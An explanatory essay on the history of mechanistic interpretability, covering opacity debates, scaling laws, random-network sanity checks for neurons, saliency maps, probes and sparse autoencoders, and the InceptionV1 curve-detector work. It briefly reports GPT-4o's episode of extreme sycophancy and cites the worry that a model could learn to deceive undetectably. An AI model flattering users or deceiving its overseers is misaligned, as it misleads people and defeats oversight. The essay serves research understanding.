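# From unreadable weights to reverse-engineered ones: the rise of mechanistic interpretability and the test of its small-model findings

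## Why networks were thought unreadable, and why scaling went ahead anyway

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, a branch of artificial intelligence research, try to work out from the numbers inside a trained neural network which algorithms it has learned. Several large AI companies now have teams for this, as do universities and a few small firms and nonprofits. For decades, though, most people who trained neural networks had treated them as black boxes. They could measure what went in and what came out, but didn't expect to follow what happened in between. Meanwhile the networks kept improving, largely because engineers made them bigger.

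### What is inside a network

A neural network is a program that turns one list of numbers into another. It consists of many small units called neurons, arranged in layers so that the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. A neuron multiplies each input by a number, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple fixed function. A common function replaces negative sums with zero. With inputs 2 and 1 and multipliers 0.5 and −3, for example, the sum is −2 and the neuron's output is 0. The multipliers, called weights or parameters, stay fixed while the network is in use, whereas the neurons' outputs, called activations, change with the network's input.

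A training program, rather than an engineer, sets a network's weights. It starts with random weights, runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one (the loss), and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. Engineers therefore know exactly how the training procedure works, but not what the network has learned from it.

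Current language models are transformers, a design that dates from 2017. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a long list of numbers (a vector) for each position in the text. This vector is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds its result to it. In each layer, attention heads first move information from earlier positions in the text to later ones, so that the vector at "it" can pick up information from the noun that "it" refers to. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer then processes each position separately with ordinary neurons. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

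*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) approximates the number of weights in a standard transformer as 12 × (number of layers) × (width of the residual stream)², leaving out the tables that convert tokens into vectors. By this formula, a model with 48 layers and a width of 1,600 has roughly 1.5 billion weights, two thirds of them in the MLP layers.

Research on such models often uses two kinds of experiment. In an ablation, a researcher removes or neutralises part of the network, for instance by setting a neuron's activation to zero, and checks how the output changes. If one ability disappears while the rest survive, that part was probably necessary for it. In activation patching, a researcher records activations while the network processes one text and copies some of them into a run on another. If copying activations from a sentence about France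 into a sentence about Italy changes the predicted capital from Rome to Paris, those activations help cause the answer.

### What people meant by opacity

In *Logical vs. Analogical or Symbolic vs. Connectionist or Neat vs. Scruffy* (1990; reprinted in *AI Magazine*, 1991), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, gave an old complaint the name "Problem of Opacity". The complaint was that the knowledge in a network's numerical coefficients is not accessible outside the network. He thought this was the most serious limitation of connectionist systems, as people then called neural networks. But "opacity" combines at least three claims, and a result that refutes one of them may not refute the others.

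The mildest claim is that nobody can read raw weights by eye. In a Usenet discussion of October 1990, Minsky complained that training ends with "an opaque vector of coefficients" and nothing a person can think about. Loren Petrich of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory replied in *Reasoning Paradigms* (Petrich, 1990), granting the point but giving a counterexample. Petrich and colleagues had trained a network to estimate the amount of hydrogen in the chamber from spectra taken during chip etching. The largest weights sat in a few small regions of the spectrum, which matched known lines of hydrogen and one line of carbon monoxide, a product of the reaction. The carbon monoxide line surprised them, so they had learned something from the weights.

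This case depends on the inputs having names. A weight attached to a known wavelength is easy to interpret, but in a deep network most of the billions of weights connect unlabeled neurons to each other. This mild claim is correct for large models.

The phrase "giant inscrutable matrices" became common on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss the risks of advanced AI, as shorthand for what is wrong with deep learning. Some writers there, of whom Eliezer Yudkowsky is the best known, concluded that AI should be built from something easier to understand. Their worry was about how long it would take to understand the matrices, not whether it could ever be done. In MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, a list of reasons to expect disaster from advanced AI, Yudkowsky said that none of the difficulties listed was impossible even for ordinary human science, given a century and unlimited retries. Others on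 the forum objected that the matrices were not the source of the problem, because any system that predicted human writing equally well would have to represent much of what people write about, and would be hard to understand whatever its parts were.

A far stronger claim, though still a respectable one, is that the weights contain no structure a person could describe, whatever tools they had. Minsky pointed out that when a network spreads its knowledge over very many connections, each one contributes too little to mean anything, and an explanation needs meaningful parts. Simon, Kunin and colleagues are optimists, but they mention in a footnote to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) how hard it is to write a function that tells cats from dogs using pixel values. People invented deep learning because they could not write such functions, so perhaps they should not expect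 to recognise one in the weights.

The statistician Leo Breiman reported similar evidence in "Statistical Modeling: The Two Cultures" (2001). He trained a small network 100 times on the same simple data, starting from new random weights each time, and got 32 distinct solutions. All had about the same error on test data, but each gave a different picture of the data. Whatever someone reads out of a single network may therefore be an accident of its random starting weights.

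It is unclear how much this proves, because networks with different weights can run the same algorithm. For example, swapping two neurons in a layer, along with all their connections, changes the list of weights but not the computation. Breiman gave no details of how the 32 solutions differed. Simon and colleagues also review newer evidence that points the other way. In many results, networks with different random starts, and even different designs, arrive at similar internal representations, increasingly so as the models get larger and better. Simon and colleagues add that this apparent agreement depends a good deal on how similarity is measured.

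Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the named researcher who came closest to believing that there was nothing describable to find in networks. In *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), he called the contents of minds "tremendously, irredeemably complex" and told researchers to stop seeking simple ways to think about them. However, he was objecting to building human ideas about space or objects into AI systems, and was not discussing people who examine a system after training.

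The claim also has anonymous defenders. In *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), Christopher Potts, a Stanford interpretability researcher, collects objections that he and his colleagues keep hearing. One is that quality and interpretability inherently conflict, so the best models will always be uninterpretable. A related objection is that faithful explanations grow along with the system until they are useless. Potts answers that networks are closed, deterministic systems designed by humans, which ought to make them easier to study than living things, and biologists have not given up on those. Simon and colleagues similarly argue that the obstacle is complexity, not opacity, since researchers can record every weight and activation.

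These replies establish that all the evidence is available, but not that it has a short description. General argument probably cannot establish that, so someone has to produce such a description for a particular network.

Trained weights look like noise, and many engineers treated them that way, but nobody seems to have held the extreme view that they literally are noise. Weights are random before training, but a network that correctly classifies examples it was not trained on cannot still be running on random numbers. Smolensky (1988), writing at the height of connectionism's first revival, reported that people usually regarded the weights as encoding the system's knowledge, and he compared their role to that of the program in a conventional computer.

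Minsky sympathized with the remaining claim, that structure may well exist but is not worth the trouble of finding. People often decide by adding up evidence, and when they value their time, he wrote, "it wouldn't pay to analyze". He also raised a subtler objection that still holds up. An accurate model of a network's insides might just repeat the network, in which case a rough model in familiar concepts would be more useful.

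Breiman made the practical case for seeking accuracy first and trying to understand why afterwards. He compared single decision trees, which anyone can follow, with random forests, in which a hundred or so trees vote. He graded trees A+ for interpretability and forests F, but on a letter-recognition task the single tree got 12.4 percent of cases wrong and the forest 3.4 percent. His best example concerns 155 hepatitis patients. A logistic regression, the kind of model doctors could read, had an error rate of 17.4 percent and singled out two variables as important. A forest had an error rate of 12.3 percent, and Breiman used it to show that the regression had picked the wrong variables. He scrambled the variables one at a time to see how much worse the forest became, and found that either of two quite different variables carried nearly all the predictive power by itself.

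Breiman wanted to understand the process that generated the data, which he called nature's black box, and he used the opaque model to get reliable information about it. Scrambling an input to see how much the model's predictions worsen is related to ablation, applied from outside the model. But he saw little reason to study the model for its own sake.

Potts addresses a blunter form of this under the heading "Analysis is overrated", the view that AI is engineering, engineering depends on results, and "understanding" is too vague to guide it. A more moderate version holds that at such an early stage it is more efficient to gather evidence messily than to stop and work out theories. Potts replies that this is like epidemiologists declaring that they can do without genetics. The comparison is a decent argument for having theories, but it does not show that any existing way of reading networks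 is worth the effort. Potts acknowledges that the record is thin in places, citing the episode in which OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behaviour, traced it by informal analysis and fixed it by changing the later training and the standing instructions. As far as the public knew in August 2025, no one had traced it to a circuit or to particular weights.

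### Earlier attempts to look inside

Minsky remarked that many connectionists seemed "to rejoice" in the opacity of their networks, but some were trying to understand them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, traces such efforts back to well before deep learning. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton showed that a network could learn to represent concepts as patterns spread over several neurons, with individual neurons encoding interpretable features of those concepts. This matters for the argument that distributed representations are unreadable, because a person could name parts of this one.

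In 1991, Jeffrey Elman studied a recurrent network, which reads a sentence one word at a time and carries an internal state from each word to the next. He used principal component analysis, which finds the few directions along which a set of vectors varies most, to trace how the internal state changed over a sentence.

Other researchers in the 1990s went further and extracted finite automata from recurrent networks, in work published by C. Lee Giles and colleagues in 1992 and by Christian Omlin and Giles in 1996. A finite automaton is a very explicit kind of algorithm, with a limited number of states and a rule for each state that gives the next state for every possible symbol. Barez and colleagues see a similarity between this work and the recent search for circuits in large language models.

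These researchers did not see themselves as founding a field, and Barez and colleagues count them as part of one only in retrospect. Still, although most researchers considered networks opaque, there was never a consensus. Their kind of work had little influence on how people built networks, and by the late 2010s there was a well-developed argument that it did not need to have any.

### The scaling attitude

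Sutton argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten methods that exploit human knowledge by a wide margin, because computation keeps getting cheaper. Within a single project, he wrote, the available computing power looks fixed, so adding human insight seems the obvious way to improve results, and in the short run it always helps. Over a longer period the gains level off, and a cruder method that uses more computation does better. His examples were chess, where massive search defeated the world champion in 1997; Go, about two decades later; speech recognition from the 1970s onwards; and computer vision. He allowed that the two kinds of work need not conflict in principle, but said that researchers who spend time on one have less for the other.

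This was a historical generalisation. Ten months later Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, turned something like it into a formula. They trained transformers ranging from 768 weights to 1.5 billion on text from the web and measured the loss, which for a language model reflects how little probability it gave, on average, to the token that actually came next. When neither data nor training time was the bottleneck, the loss followed

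L(N) = (N_c / N)^0.076

where N is the number of weights (again without the token tables) and N_c is a constant, about 8.8 × 10¹³. To see what doubling the model does, divide the loss at 2N by the loss at N. The constant cancels, and so does N:

L(2N) / L(N) = (1/2)^0.076 ≈ 0.95

Each doubling therefore cuts the loss by about 5 percent, whatever the starting size. For 1.5 billion weights the formula gives a loss of about 2.3, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. Doubling the number of weights reduces that to about nine tokens. Halving the loss would take a model about 9,000 times larger. These returns are poor but predictable, so an organisation can plan a budget around them.

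The formula includes the number of weights, N, but not their values or anything else about the network's internal workings. The network's shape hardly mattered either. A model with 6 very wide layers came within 3 percent of the loss of one with 48 narrower layers. Kaplan and colleagues compared their laws to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas using almost no information about its molecules. Researchers could therefore lower the loss without knowing what any neuron did.

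The researchers acknowledged that their formula could not hold indefinitely, since it sends the loss to zero as N grows and no model can predict human writing perfectly. They estimated that the laws had to break down somewhere around a trillion weights, give or take a factor of ten. They also advised using most of any extra computation for larger models, with five times as many weights but only twice the data for every tenfold increase in computing budget. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) links that advice to the building of very large models such as GPT-3. Later work revised the law to give data a much larger share, but the broader finding that loss falls smoothly and predictably with scale still held.

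Kaplan and colleagues were still interested in what happens inside the models. They admitted that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws, and warned that a smooth fall in loss might hide abrupt changes in what a model can do. They hoped for a theory that would explain the laws they had measured, as "statistical mechanics" explains "thermodynamics". Six years later, Simon and colleagues still list predicting the laws' exponents from first principles as an open problem.

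Potts rejects an argument he often hears, that the bitter lesson counts against interpretability because improvements that come from studying a network will be custom-made and scale will make them obsolete. He says they need not be custom-made, and his example is the way transformers keep track of word order. Researchers studied the limitations of the original scheme and replaced it with ones that worked better at scale, which helped make today's very long inputs possible. He argues that no amount of scaling the old scheme would have done this. The example is fair, but it stretches "interpretability" to cover almost any careful look at a model, and reading algorithms out of weights is a much narrower activity. Sutton's essay is also about making systems more capable, and does not address how to tell whether a system is safe to use.

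### The same people

The two attitudes had overlapping followings, at least among leading researchers. The scaling paper credits Dario Amodei with guidance throughout the project and thanks Chris Olah, who was then leading the effort to read image networks neuron by neuron, for discussions and comments on drafts. Amodei and Olah were later among the founders of the AI company Anthropic, and Amodei has since described how interpretability came to have a place there.

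Dario Amodei recalled in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025) that Olah worked on interpretability first at Google and then at OpenAI, and that Anthropic's founders decided to make it central to the new company and apply it to language models. By 2021 they were developing the basic mathematics and software to do so. These records connect only a few senior people, not whole teams, but they are enough to rule out the idea that interpretability grew up among outsiders who disapproved of scaling.

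Interpretability also began too early to be simply a reaction to scaling. Amodei dates the field's early era, when it dealt with vision models, to between 2014 and 2020, and the scaling paper did not appear until January 2020. The turn to language models could have been such a reaction, since it came after the scaling results, at a company whose founders had helped to produce them and expected the models to keep getting stronger.

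Amodei's case for interpretability assumes that scaling will continue. He wrote that people can steer the technology's progress but cannot stop it. Many of the dangers he fears come from not knowing how models work. For example, developers cannot rule out that a model has learned to deceive, because deception is hard to detect by observing behaviour. He described a race between interpretability and the models' growing intelligence, with interpretability behind. Interpretability thus shared people and institutions with scaling, and by the 2020s it was also a response to what scaling had produced.

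Amodei has a stake in the subject. He runs a company that sells these models, he said it would look for a commercial advantage in interpretability, and he conceded that his account was coloured by what he had seen himself. He may also have oversimplified the old orthodoxy a little. He wrote that the conventional wisdom for decades was that understanding the models was impossible, but Minsky and Breiman had said only that it was very hard and that one could usually get what one wanted without it.

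## Testing trained networks against random ones

If trained weights were as unreadable as noise, someone looking for meaning in them should find about as much in a network with random weights, or in random mixtures of a trained network's neurons. Researchers have made both comparisons. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) made an early one and found random mixtures of neurons about as interpretable as individual neurons, which supported the view that trained networks are opaque.

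### Neurons against random mixtures of neurons

At the time, researchers usually interpreted a neuron by collecting the images that activated it most and looking for what they had in common. Szegedy and colleagues pointed out that this takes for granted that single neurons are the right things to look at. One can treat a layer's activations for an image as a point in a space with one axis per neuron. Collecting images for neuron i then means finding the images x with the largest value of

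φ(x) · e_i

where φ(x) is the list of activations and e_i is a list with a 1 in place i and 0 everywhere else. Szegedy and colleagues replaced e_i with a random direction v, which turns the score into a randomly weighted sum of all the neurons in the layer.

They tried this on a network trained on handwritten digits and on AlexNet, a well-known classifier of photographs, using images that neither network had trained on. In the digit network, one neuron picked out digits with a diagonal straight stroke, and a random direction picked out digits with a loop at the lower left, which looked just as meaningful. Random directions in AlexNet also looked as meaningful as individual neurons. They concluded that the meaning lies in "the space, rather than the individual units".

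This was a problem for anyone hoping to understand a network by working out what each neuron stands for and then following the connections. If a random mixture of neurons is as meaningful as a single neuron, the labels depend on which of endlessly many directions the researcher happened to examine. Minsky had argued that an explanation needs meaningful parts, and neurons, the obvious candidates, now seemed no better than arbitrary mixtures.

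Szegedy and colleagues took their random directions in the activation space of a trained network. Those directions also picked out images that belonged together, so the space had some order, and the result was not evidence that the weights are noise. The comparison also relied on people looking at a few images at the extreme end of each direction, which Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged does not explain what happens on the rest of the inputs.

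### The rotation test

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the looking with counting. They merged several labelled image collections into one with 1,197 concepts, ranging from colours and textures to objects and whole scenes. In image networks of this type, each neuron scans the whole picture and produces a map of where it responded. For each neuron, they marked the places where its response was in its top 0.5 percent and compared the marked area with the area labelled as each concept. The score was the intersection over union, added up over the images:

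IoU = (area in both) / (area in either)

They called a neuron a detector for its best-scoring concept if the IoU was above 0.04, and rated each layer by how many different concepts had a detector in it.

The threshold of 0.04 is stricter than it sounds, because a neuron marks only 0.5 percent of positions. If a concept covers 5 percent of them, a neuron that never fires outside the concept still scores only 0.1. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the counts but not the ranking of networks. For the neurons in AlexNet's last convolutional layer that people could interpret, human raters accepted 71 percent of the automatic labels, compared with 91 percent of labels written by people.

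The test itself used the 256 neurons of that layer, in an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. Bau and colleagues drew a random rotation Q of the 256-dimensional space and replaced the activations f(x) with Qf(x). This gives 256 new units, each a random mixture of the old ones, which they scored against the same concepts. Rotation loses no information. If g is the rest of the network, one can put the reverse rotation Qᵀ in front of it, and

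g(QᵀQf(x)) = g(f(x))

so the altered network classifies every image exactly as before. If Szegedy and colleagues were right, the set of concepts might change but the count should stay about the same. It fell by 80 percent. With partial rotations, the count declined as the rotation got larger.

Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017) repeated the full rotation ten times on two more AlexNets in a longer version of the work, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, and found a drop in both. They also retrained the later layers on rotated activations and got 51.7 percent accuracy, compared with 51.9 percent without the rotation. Some random mixtures still looked convincing, which is probably why the earlier comparison by eye had found no difference. One picked out images of heads that seemed perfectly consistent, but its IoU over the whole dataset was lower than that of the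 best single neuron.

So neurons are not arbitrary directions, at least in these networks. Training seems to make them special, because object and part detectors began to appear only after about 10,000 training steps. Runs from different random starts had similar numbers of detectors, which is somewhat reassuring after Breiman's 32 solutions, although the detectors themselves may differ.

The 80 percent figure needs careful interpretation, however, because Bau and colleagues rotated only trained networks. The function that replaces negative sums with zero works on each neuron separately, which could make the neurons' axes stand out somewhat even before training. Rotating an untrained network would have measured this effect. The scoring also gives each neuron only its best label, so a neuron in another network that responded to both white ellipsoids and jets got only one. *Interpreting Neural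 Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) notes that neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and that researchers can often find combinations of neurons that encode single features. The neurons' own axes may therefore be much better than random ones but not the best available.

A label also doesn't show whether the network uses the neuron. *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) studied what single units contribute to classification. Anyone who tracked only performance, as the scaling attitude encourages, would have missed differences in the number of detectors. When Bau and colleagues trained an AlexNet with batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, it had far fewer detectors than the version without it but slightly higher accuracy, 50.5 percent against 50.0.

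### Saliency maps that barely depend on the weights

Comparing trained networks with random ones cast more doubt on the interpretability methods than on the networks. A saliency map is a picture of which pixels mattered to a network's decision. The simplest kind shades each pixel by its gradient, which is how much a score, such as the one for "bird", would change if that pixel changed slightly. Many refinements give cleaner pictures. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested whether the pictures depend on what the network has learned.

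"Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps" tested methods that highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. It replaced the weights of Inception v3, a trained photo classifier, with random ones in 17 stages, from the output down to the input, and redrew the maps at each stage. The plain gradient map changed, and so did GradCAM, which works from the last convolutional layer. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as they pass back through the network, produced almost the same map even after all the learned weights were gone. So did Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the GradCAM and Guided Backpropagation maps together.

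Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised more than 95 percent of them. These networks did no better than guessing on new images. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the shape of a handwritten digit, as if the network had used that shape to choose its answer.

Maps that multiply the gradient by the pixel values were more confusing. An outline of the bird survived several stages of randomisation because it came from the photograph, but the pattern of positive and negative values lost all correlation with the original map almost immediately. An edge detector, which uses no network, produces very similar pictures, and a person who expects an explanation can easily see one in them.

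*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects that the test's outcome depends on the images and the task. When a picture contains one object, a good explanation may look the same as a mere outline of it. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation's failure on ordinary photographs is therefore not conclusive, but it does mean that a sensible-looking map of such a photograph is weak evidence about the network.

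### Probes that score well on untrained networks

Language researchers ran into similar trouble with probes. A probe is a small classifier that a researcher trains to read some property, such as a word's part of speech, from a network's activations. High accuracy seems to show that the network has learned the property. Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, also probed an LSTM, a type of recurrent network, that still had its random starting weights. They varied how much labelled text the probe could learn from, and got these accuracies in percent:

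| Share of labelled text | Best trained network | Untrained network | Each word's most frequent tag |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 97.0 | 93.8 | 89.9 |
| 10% | 96.1 | 90.6 | 88.6 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 74.5 | 81.8 |

When the probe was trained on all the labels, about 50,000 sentences, the untrained network was only three points behind. With 1 percent of the labels, it did worse than a rule that looks up each word's most common tag. Zhang and Bowman suspected that a probe with plenty of labels memorises which words go with which tags. To check, they trained probes to name a neighbouring word, and the untrained networks beat every trained one, because random weights preserve information about the words rather well. The trained networks had learned something about grammar, but their advantage looked small when the probe had enough labels to memorise the tags.

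Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, directly measured how much probes memorise. They gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and trained the probe to predict it, which it can do only by memorising the list. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on real tags minus its accuracy on random ones. On the language model ELMo, a probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3 percent on real tags and 92.8 percent on random ones, for a selectivity of 4.5. A simple linear probe scored 97.2 and 71.2 percent, for a selectivity of 26.0. The two probes were almost equally accurate on real tags, but the one with a hidden layer could have learned nearly any list of tags.

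The linear probe had nearly the same accuracy on ELMo's second layer (96.6 percent) as on an untrained network that received ELMo's word vectors (96.3 percent). But its selectivity was higher on the trained layer, at 31.4 compared with 20.6, so it relied less on recognising the word there.

Accuracy on random tags is meant to measure what the probe can learn by itself, but in *Probing via Prompting* (2022), it dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one. Selectivity therefore also depends on how easily a probe can recover the word from a particular network's activations.

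### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a newer tool with the same problem. They rewrite activations as sums of a few items from a large learned dictionary, and researchers hope that each item stands for one feature. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia, a family of open language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on those of randomised versions of the same models. One version replaced every weight with noise that had the same mean and spread as the original matrix. A second did the same but kept the trained tables that convert tokens into vectors and back. A third used the models' weights from before training. As a control, the researchers fed the trained model a new random vector for every token, so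 that even two occurrences of the same word had unrelated vectors.

The dictionaries contain tens of thousands of items, too many to label by hand, so Heap and colleagues used a standard automatic score. A language model reads passages that strongly activate an item and writes a description of it. The model is then given passages with some tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activate the item. They scored 100 items from each SAE. In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control stayed near chance.

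The items in trained and randomised models differed in ways the average score did not show. For one item in a fully randomised model, the strongest examples all contained the token "Stark": Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model's description of it was nouns for people or entities with authority over something. Heap and colleagues measured how widely each item's activation was spread over different tokens. This spread grew from layer to layer in the trained models but not in the randomised ones. In the 6.9-billion-weight model, only the trained version had items that responded to many different tokens and still fitted their descriptions.

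A little algebra suggests why a random network yields describable items at all. Suppose an activation vector is x = Dz, where the columns of D are the directions of many possible items and z is mostly zeros. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions have changed, but the same few entries of z are active. Text is already sparse before a network processes it, since each position holds one token out of a large vocabulary. In toy experiments, small random networks also made their inputs look sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether preserving or adding sparseness matters more in transformers.

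Heap and colleagues themselves raise a possible defense of SAEs, which is that an SAE may be correctly describing what a random network does when it carries the tokens forward. The mistake would then be to take a high average score as a sign of learned computation. Earlier results also limit the finding. Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic found that automatic scores distinguished trained one-layer transformers from random ones, and Heap and colleagues likewise saw lower scores for random versions of their smaller models. Karvonen and colleagues found that SAEs were much better at extracting meaningful structure from trained chess networks than from random ones. Heap and colleagues respond that rare words in language already line up with concepts, whereas a useful chess concept such as a knight fork need not be rare. They do not claim that SAEs find nothing extra in trained models.

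In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the SAE instead of the model. They used a trained model, Gemma-2-2B, and fixed part of each SAE at or near random values. These baselines scored about the same as ordinary SAEs on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and targeted edits to the model (0.73 against 0.72). However, the rest of each SAE still learns from real activations, and one variant lets each dictionary direction move until its cosine similarity to its random start is 0.8. A direction of length 1 at that limit can still have a learned component of length 0.6, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. The close scores are therefore stronger evidence against the benchmarks than against SAEs.

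Korznikov and colleagues' other experiment counts more heavily against SAEs. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time and some active much less often than others. Three of the four SAE designs each explained about 71 percent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the directions, almost all of them common ones. The fourth recovered 43 percent.

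### What a method has to show

A method's output should at least change when the thing it is supposed to describe changes. A claim about neurons should therefore be tested against rotated neurons, and a claim about learning against random weights. Even a random network has structure from its design and its inputs, which is why edges appeared in saliency maps and single tokens in SAE dictionaries. The choice of baseline can also make a method look better than it is. The weights that Heap and colleagues redrew at the trained models' scale behaved more like trained weights than the true starting weights did. Comparing with the starting weights alone would therefore have made SAE scores look more informative.

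The evidence is the gap between the trained and random networks on a task where they should differ. A probe accuracy of 97 percent means little if an untrained network gets 94. Barez and colleagues cite recent calls for interpretability claims to be falsifiable and reproducible, and comparing against a random network is a fairly easy way to test whether a claim is false.

Beating the random-network baseline shows that training changed something and that the method can detect it. To show that the network uses what the method found, a researcher has to intervene, by ablation or activation patching. Showing that the description is correct and complete is harder, and requires either a network whose workings are known in advance or an account of the weights detailed enough to predict what the network will do.

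## InceptionV1: the first attempt to read an algorithm from the weights

Between March 2020 and April 2021, researchers at OpenAI tried to describe the weights of a trained network in enough detail that others could check the description. They chose InceptionV1, a network Google researchers had designed in 2014 to classify photographs. Chris Olah led the work, and Amodei counts him among the first to try systematically to understand how neural networks work inside. The team published the results in the online journal Distill as the "Circuits thread", a series of illustrated articles. InceptionV1 is small by today's standards, with about 10,000 neurons, but it was trained on ordinary photographs, and nobody knew in advance what it had learned from them.

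### Why the work got a new name

Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" for this work, and it first appeared publicly in the Circuits thread. At the time, as Saphra and Wiegreffe recount in *Mechanistic?* (2024), machine learning mostly meant image classification and interpretability mostly meant saliency maps, which many researchers had come to distrust. Olah recalled that shortly before he left Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, a senior colleague told him matter-of-factly that "all interpretability is bullshit". Olah wanted a name that would get people like this to take a second look, because he had a different goal, which was to understand how a network's weights correspond to algorithms.

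A description of the weights should hold for every image, whereas a saliency map concerns one image at a time. Saphra and Wiegreffe agree that this approach was new in computer vision, but say it was much less new in language research, where people had already been studying neurons and internal mechanisms for years.

### Three speculative claims

In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues based the programme on three claims. The first is that features are the fundamental units of neural networks and that each corresponds to a direction, a weighted combination of the neurons in a layer (often just one neuron). The second is that weights connect features into circuits, which researchers can study rigorously. The third, universality, is that similar features and circuits form in different networks trained on different tasks.

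Olah and colleagues called all three claims speculative and stated them strongly on purpose. They followed the example of Theodor Schwann, who made three claims about cells in 1839. Two survive in modern biology, but the third, about how cells form, was badly wrong. Olah and colleagues had worked examples for features and circuits, but said they could offer only anecdotes for universality.

Petrich's network had named inputs, but in an image network only the first layer's weights connect to something known, the pixels. The plan was to first work out what the neurons in each layer respond to, so that the weights between layers would connect neurons that were already understood.

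The researchers used feature visualisation to label neurons quickly. A program starts from random noise and keeps adjusting the pixels to make one neuron respond more strongly. Olah compared the resulting picture to a variable name. The picture is easier to remember than "4b:409" and gives some evidence of what the neuron does, but not conclusive evidence.

### How the network builds a curve detector

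The best-studied circuit ends in ten neurons in the fifth layer, which goes by the name mixed3b. Each responds to curves with a radius of around 60 pixels, and each prefers a different orientation. InceptionV1 applies the same neurons at every position in an image, so the weights from one neuron to another form a small grid, here 5 by 5, with one weight for each relative position. The activation of a curve detector at position p is

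h(p) = max(0, b + Σ W_k(d) · a_k(p + d))

where a_k is the activation of neuron k in the previous layer, d runs over the 25 relative positions, W_k(d) is the weight for that neuron and position, and b is a constant. A positive weight excites the curve detector and a negative one inhibits it.

Many of the inputs come from cruder curve detectors in the layer before. When the early detector and the later one have similar orientations, the large positive weights in the grid form an arc that matches the curve, with small negative or zero weights around them. When the orientations are opposite, the weights along the arc are negative. Weights from line detectors are positive wherever a line in that direction would be tangent to the curve. For an arch, this means horizontal lines at the top and steeper ones down the sides.

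Some made-up numbers show why this works. Suppose the arc covers five positions, each with a weight of +1 from the matching early detector and −1 from the opposing one, and b is −2. An arch activates the matching detector at all five positions, giving 5 − 2 = 3. A straight line that fits the arc at one position gives 1 − 2 = −1, which becomes 0. A curve that bends the other way and activates the opposing detector at three positions gives −3 − 2 = −5, which also becomes 0.

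The network also builds the early detectors from simpler parts, combining the first layer's small edge detectors into lines and then into small curves. The weights rotate with the detector's orientation, so someone who understands one of the ten circuits more or less understands the other nine. Olah and colleagues call this pattern equivariance.

The picture is incomplete. Between the two layers, the network first squeezes the activations into fewer values, and the published grids multiply the two steps together, which ignores one of the functions that replace negative sums with zero. The researchers also did not understand the role of many smaller weights.

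### Seven kinds of evidence

Olah and colleagues gave seven arguments that these neurons really detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) developed the first four in detail.

1. Feature visualisation produced curves every time, even when the researchers rewarded the program for making varied images.
2. The ImageNet photographs that excited a neuron most contained curves at its preferred orientation. Those that excited it moderately contained flatter or tilted ones.
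3. Simple drawings of curves raised a neuron's activation by as much as 24 standard deviations above its average, and colour and brightness made little difference. Angles excited it less than smooth curves did.
4. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one detector gradually stopped responding as the next one started.
5. The weights leading into the neurons form a curve-detecting algorithm.
6. Neurons in the next layer use the curve detectors to build detectors for circles, spirals and other curved shapes.
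7. The researchers could write weights by hand that behaved much like the learned ones.

The evidence from photographs is less clear-cut than the list suggests. Nick Cammarata sorted more than 800 pictures by hand, without seeing how strongly each had activated one of the neurons. Strong activations coincided with curves. But the neuron was active in only 11 percent of cases, usually weakly, and he had noticed no curve in many of the pictures that activated it weakly. When Cammarata and colleagues weighted the cases by activation strength, clear and imperfect curves together accounted for 55 percent of the total.

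Cammarata and colleagues put much of the remainder down to labelling errors. After labelling hundreds of pictures, Cammarata was seeing afterimages, and visualisations of what had excited the neuron revealed faint curves in many pictures he had labelled as having none. This defence is somewhat circular, because the researchers built the visualisations from the previous layer's features, many of which are themselves lines and curves. They also found that the neurons were fragile, since barely visible changes to a drawn curve could shift the activation by several standard deviations.

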